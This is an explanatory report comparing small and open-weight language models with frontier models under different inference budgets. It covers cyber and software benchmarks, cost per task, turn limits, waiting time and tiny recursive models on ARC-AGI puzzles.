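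*More compute, more capability*, a later AISI analysis, estimates the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the frontier trend. The gap between the two grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

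Extra budget can also help weaker models more than frontier models once frontier models reliably solve a set of tasks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could improve only weaker models' results on those tasks.

Results on software tasks are more mixed. In its study of task lengths, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) also says that agents gain less than people do from extra spending on most current tasks. AISI cites METR's results as a reason its own finding may not hold for all software work.

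McFadyen and colleagues, who tested only closed models, found small gains beyond the budgets that evaluators usually allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, scores had nearly stopped rising, and raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. That was an increase of only 37% in the budget. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far below the 11.7 points that a tenfold increase added on FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems. The usual limits were also already high, and AISI reports that scores on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

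Some of the benefit of a larger token limit comes from being able to finish longer tasks, which Greenblatt's Redwood Research post separates from inference scaling. AISI looked up the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of METR's 211 software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. That minimum grew as a power of the time a skilled person needs, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling that time multiplies the minimum by about 1.6 to 2. Because each minimum comes from the most efficient success by any model tested, a small model that makes more mistakes would presumably need more tokens.

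Beyond the minimum, a user has to decide whether to extend one run or begin another. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Choosing the best of many independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. Continuing a single session gained more than that at first and less later, so a user with a large enough budget does better by starting new sessions.

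Starting new sessions works for a small model if one session is long enough to finish the task. If it isn't, the multipliers in the table above apply, unless the model can save sound partial work and pass it to the next session. METR sees some reason to think that new frontier models make certain scores possible that earlier models could hardly have reached at any cost. If so, the models differ in the highest scores they can reach, and dividing the budget differently would not remove that difference.

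### Open-weight agents on real security bugs

SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark from May 2026, compared open-weight and closed models on 344 known vulnerabilities in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code and the type of bug, and had 90 minutes to write an input that triggered the bug. The open-weight models used an average of 7.2 million tokens and 102 tool calls per task, while the closed models used 20.9 million tokens and 355 calls. Every open-weight model solved less than 4% of the tasks.

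| Model | Tasks solved | Average tokens per task | Runs that used all 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 13.9 million | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 17.2 million | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 31.7 million | 60% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 3.8% | 8.1 million | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 2.3% | 7.8 million | 1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 0.6% | 5.9 million | 4% |

The open-weight models ran out of time in 4.6% of their runs and the closed models in 23.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for nearly all of the difference. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 also rarely ran out of time, and they too gave up on most of the tasks they failed. Stopping early therefore does not separate the open-weight models from the strongest closed ones, although the benchmark's creators take the difference in timeouts as a sign that open-weight models explore less deeply.

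The number of tokens doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5.5 used 1.7 times as many tokens as GLM-5 and solved 15 times as many tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 used more than twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but solved about half as many tasks.

Of the inputs that the graders rejected, 85 of 1,298 from closed models still crashed the program, though in the wrong place or in the wrong way, compared with only 9 of 2,179 from open-weight models. The open-weight agents seldom saw any sign of progress to build on, so more time on the same approach would probably have helped them little. Claude Opus 4.6 had more to gain from extra time, since it solved 61% of the tasks it finished on one of the browser engines. However, the tasks that an agent finishes in time are likely to be the easier ones.

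Nobody made the open-weight agents continue after they stopped, so the results can't show what they would have achieved with a larger budget. The harnesses also differed. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran in their own companies' coding agents, and the open-weight models ran in OpenCode, a general one. The three open-weight models each have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, too many for a consumer's computer, so their failures can't be attributed to small size in that sense.

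### Newer open-weight models

Within months, newer open-weight models were doing better on long tasks. Irregular tested two of them on short technical tasks, attacks with several stages, and open-ended research into real systems. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, with 750 billion parameters, showed about as much technical depth on the short tasks as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the staged attacks, often completing the first stage and then failing to carry its progress through the rest. AISI's July 2026 comparison also found that open-weight models were further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks.

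Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (104 billion active), was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's staged attacks. At the end of 2025, every model with public results had scored zero on these tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of an attack, interpreting feedback from tools and recovering from failed approaches, which are the abilities the repair calculation depends on. But it solved none of the open-ended research tasks, and Irregular still considers the best closed models clearly ahead in sustained work.

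TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 also completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. No model in AISI's earlier tests had finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so Kimi K3 probably made good use of tens of millions. GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. With so few attempts, the difference between one completion and three could easily be chance. But the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, placed Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models both on this network and at developing exploits (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

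GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which involves attacks on hardened software, in tests by its developer, Z.ai. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger an error to confirm a vulnerability, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

The weakness that SEC-bench Pro found in May was therefore not a lasting feature of open-weight models. But the models that overcame it are among the largest open-weight models, and Kimi K3 uses more parameters for each token than most small models have in total. For small models, the nearest evidence is the command-line experiment by Suvarna and colleagues. With a perfect grader, 32 attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model beat one attempt by GLM-5.2 only on the easier set of tasks. The experiment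 split the budget among separate attempts, so it doesn't show how far a model of that size would get in one long run with reliable checks along the way.

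## Small models on large budgets against frontier models at default settings

Claims that a small model has caught up with a frontier model often rest on an unequal comparison, in which the small model gets a large inference budget and the frontier model runs at its developer's default setting. The result can help a buyer choose between the two, but it is weak evidence about which is more capable.

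### When unequal budgets are fair

For a buyer with a fixed budget, the relevant comparison between models is total cost, not token count. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash got 82.5% right at its maximum effort setting, and GPT-5.4 got 82.0% at medium effort. DeepSeek used 26 times as many output tokens, but its output for the whole set cost $4.70, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4, so DeepSeek is the better choice on a $5 budget.

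These scores don't show that the two models are equally capable, because GPT-5.4 has higher effort settings too. When its successor GPT-5.5 went from medium to "xhigh" on these questions, its score rose from 86% to 90% and its cost from $28.20 to $79.60. But $79.60 would pay for almost 17 passes through the set with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model had one attempt per question, so the results don't show how much repeated attempts would have helped. Du and colleagues picked questions on which models' output lengths differ widely, so the 26-fold difference is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary test.

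A fixed budget can also pay for two models. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) evaluates 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, then simulates a policy in which a small model tries first and a large one takes over if the small one runs out of time. In the simulation, this lowered the cost without lowering accuracy. The policy can work with a small model that is weaker than the large one, as long as it finishes enough of the easy tasks.

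### Attack and defense under the same spending caps

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared models under the same dollar limits. To test attack skills, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition challenges in which an agent has to find a hidden string. Each model attempted every challenge three times, usually with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. The researchers then replayed the finished attempts with a cap of $0.80 and counted any that went over it as failures.

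| Model | Solved at $0.80 | Solved at $2.10 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |

The larger cap halved the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, from 15.4 points to 7.7. GPT-5.5 had little room left to improve, but DeepSeek also gained in relative terms, failing 2.8 times as often as GPT-5.5 at the lower cap and 2.3 times as often at the higher one.

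Unequal budgets can also distort a comparison. DeepSeek was 12 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 when both had $2.10, but its lead would have been 31 points if only Opus had been limited to $0.80. The same mismatch would have mattered much less with GPT-5.5, because it solved most challenges cheaply. Even at $0.80, GPT-5.5 was five points ahead of DeepSeek at $2.10.

DeepSeek made up some of the difference by making more tool calls. It averaged 145 per attempt, seven times as many as GPT-5.5, and was still solving new challenges after 800 calls, whereas most models stopped gaining at about 50. The extra calls eliminated its price advantage. Kassianik and colleagues report that each solved challenge cost $1.45 with DeepSeek and $1.16 with GPT-5.5. (Both figures include all three attempts at each challenge, so one successful attempt cost about a third as much.) By the same measure, the challenges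 that DeepSeek solved within the lower cap cost $1.03 each, and the four additional challenges it solved with the higher cap cost about $4.60 each.

Refusals make some of the closed models' scores meaningless as measures of ability. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. In a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, it scored 87.2%. DeepSeek, which never refused, scored 77 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's first result and slightly below its second. Verification may not explain the whole change, since the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored seven points lower in its later run. The refusals do limit what a person with an unverified account can do, but they should not count as evidence that an open-weight model is more capable.

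The defensive test gave a different result. Agents searched logs to investigate two simulated security incidents and answered 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. Doubling DeepSeek's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance. But DeepSeek didn't use the extra money. Its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, and a separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of its 93 attempts. The test therefore doesn't show whether more work would have helped.

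Kassianik and colleagues think that extra searches on this test often come after an agent has already missed the key piece of evidence. Claude Opus 4.8's results support that view, since it scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made 4,450 under the same cap. But the test has been public for years. Given only the question and no tools, Opus still scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 54.9%, presumably from memory. The published results of this check cover only closed models, so it is unclear how much of their lead over DeepSeek comes from remembered answers.

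### A turn limit that changed the ranking

A message limit can constrain cheap models even when they have budget left. In CTI-REALM, a test of defensive cybersecurity work, an agent reads a report about an intrusion, searches logs for traces of it, and writes a query and a rule to detect it. The published version allows 70 messages per task. An agent that reaches the limit scores zero on the whole task, including the stages it had already passed.

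*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) raised the message limit to 300 and compared 26 models on 50 tasks in October 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash had run out of messages on 12 tasks at the old limit, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 out of 1. The open-weight GLM-5.3-flash gained even more and took first place from Kimi K3, which had led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.01 at the old limit.

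The last column of the table comes from a stricter check. The benchmark grades the log entries that an agent pastes into its answer. For 36 of the tasks, Garg and colleagues instead ran each submitted query and scored the events it returned, penalizing both missed events and false ones.

| Model | Overall score | Cost of 50 tasks | Score of the query when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash (open-weight) | 0.74 | $2 | 0.70 |
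| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.72 | $32 | 0.70 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0.71 | $28 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.69 | $50 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 0.68 | $10 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | at least $9 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.55 | at least $0.28 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 0.27 | $0.51 | 0.20 |

GLM-5.3-flash matched the best closed models but probably did not beat them. Its score of 0.74 comes from a run limited to 150 messages, after which the researchers reran only the two unfinished tasks with a limit of 300. A complete run at 300 scored 0.70, which would have put the model third. Achieving either score cost a small fraction of what it cost to run Grok-4.6 or Claude Opus 5.

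The most relevant result for small models is that Qwen3.8-27B matched GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score. GPT-OSS-20B, which is somewhat smaller and older, came last. Closed models scored higher on the stricter check, with a median of 0.71 compared with 0.57 for open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the study, outscored GLM-5.3-flash on that check.

Lifting the turn limit was fair to the closed models because five of them finished every task under a lower limit and did not need extra turns. The closed models might have gained from reasoning longer at each turn, but the study ran nearly every model at its default setting, which for Claude Haiku 4.5 means no reasoning. The results therefore apply to models as people usually buy them and don't show what the closed models could do at higher effort.

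### Price per token and cost per task

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Chen and others in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons. Weaker models often take more steps and write more at each step. This is part of the reason expensive models ranked best in *FormulaCode* (2026), which tests models on speeding up large programs, even after an adjustment for cost.

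Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in November 2026, shows how heavy token use reduces the savings from a low price. The model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and the company planned to release the weights later. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and records their costs, reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that the model wrote about 150,000 output tokens per task, compared with 31,000 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort.

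Inkling 2 Small cost $1.18 per task, compared with $10.02 for Sonnet, and had a similar overall score. It scored 18 points higher than the first Inkling-Small, but it generated four times as many tokens and cost almost six times as much as the earlier model's $0.20 per task.

Output tokens account for only a small part of that bill. At $1 per million, 150,000 output tokens cost 15 cents, so the remaining $1.03 must have paid for input. An agent resends its growing transcript to the model at every turn, and the user pays for it each time, usually at a discount for cached text. In the CTI-REALM runs, output was at most 3.2% of all tokens processed. GLM-5.3-flash produced 1.5 times as much output as Claude Opus 5 but cost $2 instead of $50 because its tokens were much cheaper. When a model answers without a long transcript, reasoning accounts for much more of the cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026)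 puts its median share at 94.7% across runs with reasoning turned on.

A model with a higher price per token can also be the better value. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used a third as many tokens on coding tasks. The two models cost about the same per task, and Astra scored two points higher.

A small model can use more compute than a much larger one and still answer fewer questions correctly. The clearest example is in the Qwen3.5 family, where Du and colleagues found that the 9B model generated 4.4 times as many tokens as the 397B model and got 21.5% of the questions right, while the larger model got 67.5%. The larger model has 17 billion active parameters, so it does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token. At two operations per active parameter per token, the 9B model still did 2.3 times as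 much arithmetic in total and about seven times as much per correct answer.

### New cheap models and old flagships

Frontier developers' own cheaper models can soon match a flagship's results at a much lower cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra on a general index. Both ran at maximum effort, and Sol cost $0.72 per task while Astra cost $3.26. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

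Extra inference is not the main explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and its tasks cost 22% as much, so it can't have used many more tokens per task. OpenAI probably trained the newer model better, though it hasn't published the size of either model.

The comparison is also with an old flagship. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Buyers could get the performance of September's flagship for much less, but the best model was ahead again. The Sol models also don't match GPT-6 Astra on every kind of work. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol.

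### Waiting for the answer

Giving a cheap model a larger inference budget usually means waiting longer for its answer. If both models in the OckBench comparison wrote 100 tokens per second, GPT-5.4 would finish an average answer in 32 seconds and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 14 minutes. The steps in a single line of reasoning have to run one after another, as do tool calls that depend on each other, whereas separate attempts can run in parallel.

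*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) measured time and cost on a long task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol each had to turn 11 pages of a mathematics textbook into proofs that the proof checker Lean would accept. DeepSeek took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $4.24, while GPT-6.1 Sol took 1 hour and 32 minutes and cost an estimated $26.68. The two models produced almost the same amount of output, but DeepSeek processed three times as much input.

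The two models' finished work differed slightly. DeepSeek left one claim unproved, and someone had to tell it four times to continue. GPT-6.1 Sol had a more elaborate workflow, with separate agents reviewing its work, and received two clarifications from the researchers. The comparison is therefore only a rough guide to the tradeoff, which here was about two and a half times the wait for a sixth of the price. That suits a job that can run overnight, but it suits a programmer waiting at a screen much less and may be unacceptable to a defender responding to an attack in progress.

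### Default settings and prompts

Default effort varies between models. In July 2026, Moon tested requests that left out the effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna used medium effort, while the documented default for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 was high. At these defaults, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. The price difference reflects both the models and their effort levels.

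Low effort can also make a capable model perform poorly if the instructions are vague. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a coding task on which Kimi K3 succeeded 47% of the time at low effort when it received only the original bug report. At high effort it succeeded 99% of the time, and with more structured descriptions of the same task the success rate was 99.6%. A comparison that used the bug report and low effort would have understated the model's achievable success rate by about half. But this was one of five tasks, and on most of the others neither effort nor wording made much difference.

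An ordinary prompt can put larger models at a disadvantage. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Hakim then asked three small and four large models to answer these problems very briefly, with a limit of 50 words in mathematics. The large models improved by 26 points and the small ones lost 3, which cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. On the grade-school mathematics problems among them, the small models' 13-point lead became an 8-point lead for the large ones.

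These were older models without long reasoning, and the 115 problems are 8% of the total. Hakim also chose those problems because the large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have closed some of the gap. The experiment still shows that a large model can perform below its ability because of the prompt, and that having the model write less sometimes fixes this.

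### What a fair comparison reports

A buyer may need only the score, cost and waiting time of each model at the settings on offer. A claim that one model has caught up with another needs more:

- the exact version of each model, the date, and the effort setting that it actually used
- both models' scores at several of the same budgets, and whether each was still improving at the highest
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, how many attempts each limit stopped, and how much the models really spent
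- the cost of all attempts, including failures, repeated input and any verifier, with the date of the prices
- the time from the first request to a finished answer
- refusals and technical failures, counted separately from wrong answers
- the prompt and harness, and whether the researchers had adjusted them to suit one of the models

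## Very small models on the ARC puzzles

The boldest claims for small models are based on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, on which a network with 7 million parameters outscored several leading language models of 2025. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, has almost 100,000 times as many parameters. The network runs hundreds of times on each puzzle to improve its answer, but most of its ability comes from training on the puzzles it has to solve, so its result is not a clear case of extra computation making up for size. Frontier models have since scored far higher.

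### The puzzles

Each ARC-AGI puzzle demonstrates an unstated rule with a few pairs of colored grids, each an input and its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new test input. For example, the rule might be to fill closed blue outlines with yellow and leave outlines with a gap empty. If the test input contains a closed square and a square with a missing corner, the right answer fills only the closed one. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

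The researcher François Chollet devised the puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains them and runs a yearly contest, describes version 1 (2019) as a challenge for deep learning and version 2 (2025) as one for reasoning systems. Version 2 is much harder, partly because its puzzles often combine several rules. In the example, the fill color might depend on the number of corners, with a key to the colors elsewhere in the grid. ARC Prize publishes some of the puzzles and keeps others hidden so it can test systems on puzzles their developers have never seen.

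### A network that revises its own draft

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, a network with only two layers. It works with the input grid, a draft of the output grid and a hidden state, a block of numbers that serves as its working notes. It produces an answer as follows:

1. The network reads the input, the draft and the hidden state, and updates the hidden state. It does this six times.
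2. The same network reads the hidden state and the draft, and updates the draft.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 twice more, which completes one round of improvement.
4. It goes through 16 rounds, each starting from the draft and hidden state that the previous round produced.

A final layer turns the draft into colors for all the cells at once. The network runs 336 times in total, which is equivalent to passing the puzzle through 672 layers.

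During training, a program compares the draft with the right answer after every round and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. There are only about a thousand ARC puzzles, so Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each by swapping colors and by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids. At test time, TRM answers the altered copies too, and a program reverses the alterations in its answers and picks the most common one.

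With only 1,000 training examples, a four-layer network solved fewer difficult Sudokus (79.5%) than a two-layer network (87.4%), although both did about the same amount of processing. More repetition helped only up to a point. The score rose from 63.2% to 87.4% as Jolicoeur-Martineau increased the processing in each round from 7 layers to 42, then fell to 84.2% at 72.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public puzzles of version 1 and 7.8% on those of version 2. In ARC Prize's own test of the model, it scored 40% on version 1, at $1.76 per task, and 6.2% on version 2, at $2.10 per task. Jolicoeur-Martineau also compared TRM with language models of the time. TRM beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% on version 1 and 4.9% on version 2, and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 15.8% and 1.3%. It trailed Grok 4, which scored 66.7% and 16.0%, and a system built around Grok 4, which scored 79.6% and 29.4%.

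### Where the ability comes from

TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), an earlier design from the Singapore lab Sapient. HRM has 27 million parameters in two networks, a slow planner and a fast worker, an arrangement its developers based on the brain. They reported a score of 41% on the public puzzles of version 1. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports verified scores of 32% on version 1's hidden puzzles, at $1.48 per task, and 2% on version 2, at $1.68 per task.

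ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. An ordinary network of the same size, without the planner and worker, came within about five points of the original. Repeated revision mattered much more. Training with one revision instead of none added 13 points, and training with up to eight passes instead of one doubled the score.

However, revision helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass. Giving the first model more passes on the test puzzles added less than that.

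TRM behaves similarly. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took the copy of the model that ARC Prize had used and tested it on the 400 public puzzles of version 1. Its answers were 38.25% correct after the first recursion step, 40.5% after the fourth, and still 40.5% after the sixth. Voting over the 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle made a larger difference, raising the score from 29.25% with a single answer to 40%. That gain is worthwhile, but any model can get this kind of gain from a majority vote. Even without the vote, and with almost no revision at test time, the tiny network would keep most of its score.

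Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM depends completely on puzzle identifiers. Each altered copy of a puzzle has its own identifier, which TRM takes as input along with the grid. When they replaced this identifier with a blank or random one, its score fell from 40% to zero.

That result follows from the design, though it may look like evidence of cheating. As ARC Prize explains for HRM, the network gets only the test input and the puzzle's identifier when it answers, not the demonstrations, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that identifier. The training data therefore includes the demonstrations from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. Without the right identifier, the network can't determine which of hundreds of rules to apply.

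The same design means that HRM and TRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. They learn surprisingly little from other puzzles. HRM scored 41% with the full training set, and still scored 31% when ARC Prize left out 560 other puzzles and trained it only on the demonstrations from the 400 test puzzles. CompressARC goes further, learning from one puzzle at a time with no earlier training. ARC Prize put its score at roughly 20% to 34% on version 1 and 4% on version 2.

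### Training on the test puzzle

HRM and TRM rely on a kind of test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using a task's own examples. This is a form of inference scaling because each new set of tasks requires extra computation, but that computation changes the model instead of generating more text.

Akyürek and colleagues applied the method to language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. A puzzle's demonstrations come with answers, so a program can hide the output of one and ask the model to predict it from the others. Doing this for each demonstration in a puzzle with three gives three practice puzzles, and changing the colors and orientation gives many more. The program trains the model on these before the model attempts the real test. According to Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, this improved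 accuracy on ARC.

The method avoids one of the main difficulties for small models because it needs no separate verifier. The practice puzzles have known answers, so the model can learn from every mistake. But the method works only on tasks that come with solved examples closely resembling the question, and a newly reported software bug or an open research problem has no such examples.

NVARC, the team that won the 2025 contest, also used test-time training. Its two members, both researchers at NVIDIA, started from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Before the contest, they trained it on 3.26 million altered puzzles, many of them synthetic. During the contest, their system trained a small set of added parameters separately for each puzzle. It scored 24.03% on version 2 at about $0.20 per task, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

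NVARC's model is about 570 times the size of TRM, yet it cost a tenth as much per task and scored almost four times as high. But the two costs cover different things. ARC Prize says HRM's cost was relatively high because its training and testing happened in a single run. The same presumably applies to TRM, which learns in the same way. NVARC did most of its training in advance and started from a model the Qwen Team had paid for, so its 20 cents per task includes neither expense. For a buyer with a fixed set of puzzles, the larger model would still have been cheaper to use.

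Very small models can be much cheaper than TRM. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network scored 44% on the public puzzles of version 1, about the same as TRM, and 7% on version 2.

### How the 2026 systems compare

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on version 2 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. The year before, NVARC had won with 24.03%.

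The contest rules keep the systems fairly small. They run without internet access, so they can't use a frontier model hosted elsewhere. They have 12 hours to attempt 240 puzzles on four Nvidia L4 chips with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-parameter model would need about five times the chips' combined memory, even when compressed. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

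Results on the hidden puzzles of version 2 show how far the tiny models are from the best systems:

| System | Year | Parameters | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2025 | 27 million | 2% | $1.68 |
| TRM | 2025 | 7 million | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| NVARC | 2025 | 4 billion | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | not published | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B at "xhigh" effort | 2026 | 27 billion | 42.4% | $0.45 |
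| Nguyen and Trinh's best system | 2026 | 125 billion, 6 billion active | 56.7% | up to $0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2026 | not published | 84.6% | — |
| Fields Model | 2026 | — | 91.25% | up to $0.42 |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize (2025), which also lists a system from Poetiq that repeatedly refined its answers and reached 54% at $30 per task. Gemini's score is from an IntuitionLabs table that runs to April 2026. The table also lists 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and 95.1% and 97.9% for two systems that refine a language model's answers. ARC Prize uses more than one hidden set, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

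Given these systems, TRM's lead over the models of early 2025 is no longer very informative. Faisal reports that the best very small model in 2026 had 76 million parameters and scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is almost six times TRM's score, but below Claude Opus 4.5's score from a year earlier and far below the scores of the 2026 winners.

Purpose-built systems on modest hardware have caught up, however. The contest winner scored higher than the general models in the table, and Nguyen and Trinh slightly exceeded Poetiq's 2025 score at about a seventieth of the cost. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules or programs, and to adaptation at test time. The cost per task excludes the work of finding a successful method, and 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across the contests for versions 2 and 3.

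### Three sizes on the same four chips

Nguyen and Trinh ran models of three sizes under the contest's limits, which makes their study the best evidence here about size. After they improved each system, NVARC's 4B model averaged 33.1%, Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.0%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 56.7%. Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active, and they had to remove some of its less useful parts to leave enough memory for reasoning. Repeated runs of the 4B system varied by about two points, so the differences between the models are probably not due to chance, although the larger models had too few runs to be sure.

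Given equal hardware and time, the model with more stored parameters won each time. But Flash-Next needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token that the 27B model does, so by that measure it is the smaller model. Flash-Next also had a tool for checking its programs. These results fit earlier evidence that a model with many stored and few active parameters can make good use of a limited inference budget.

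How a system used its budget mattered almost as much as which model it used. The 27B system started at 26.8% and gained 17 points, mostly from changes in how it ran. It made one long attempt at every test input before making a second attempt at any. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the rule, and the system checked the program against the demonstrations. This check takes little compute, but wrong programs can pass it.

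TRM needs very little memory, but in this comparison it does at least as much arithmetic per puzzle as Qwen3.8-27B, which is almost 4,000 times its size and solves about seven times as many puzzles. Under the contest limits, Qwen3.8-27B can write about 62,000 tokens per test input. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 3.3 quadrillion operations. By the same rule, running TRM's 7 million parameters 336 times on a grid of 900 cells takes about 4.2 trillion operations, and doing so for 1,000 altered copies takes 4.2 quadrillion. The estimate is rough, and it leaves out TRM's training.

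### What a narrow solver shows about general models

Some researchers see the tiny models as evidence that reasoning doesn't require enormous networks. TRM's design also works on other puzzles, solving 85.3% of a set of hard mazes on which DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini all scored zero. Vakde values ARC as a test of how much a model can learn from very few examples, and recommends ignoring language models for that purpose. On this view, it doesn't matter that a frontier model scores higher after training on a large part of the internet. A person with one well-defined problem may not need a general model. The 2026 contest showed that a specialized system can match frontier models on such a problem for less than 50 cents a task.

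Others doubt that success on these puzzles carries over to other tasks. ARC Prize points out that HRM does not output the rule it has learned, and expects that the approach will not generalize. Jolicoeur-Martineau's results show that the networks are specialized. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku (87.4%) solved none of the mazes, and the version that could solve mazes scored 74.7% on Sudoku. Each kind of puzzle also needed its own training run, and none of these networks can follow an instruction or write a program.

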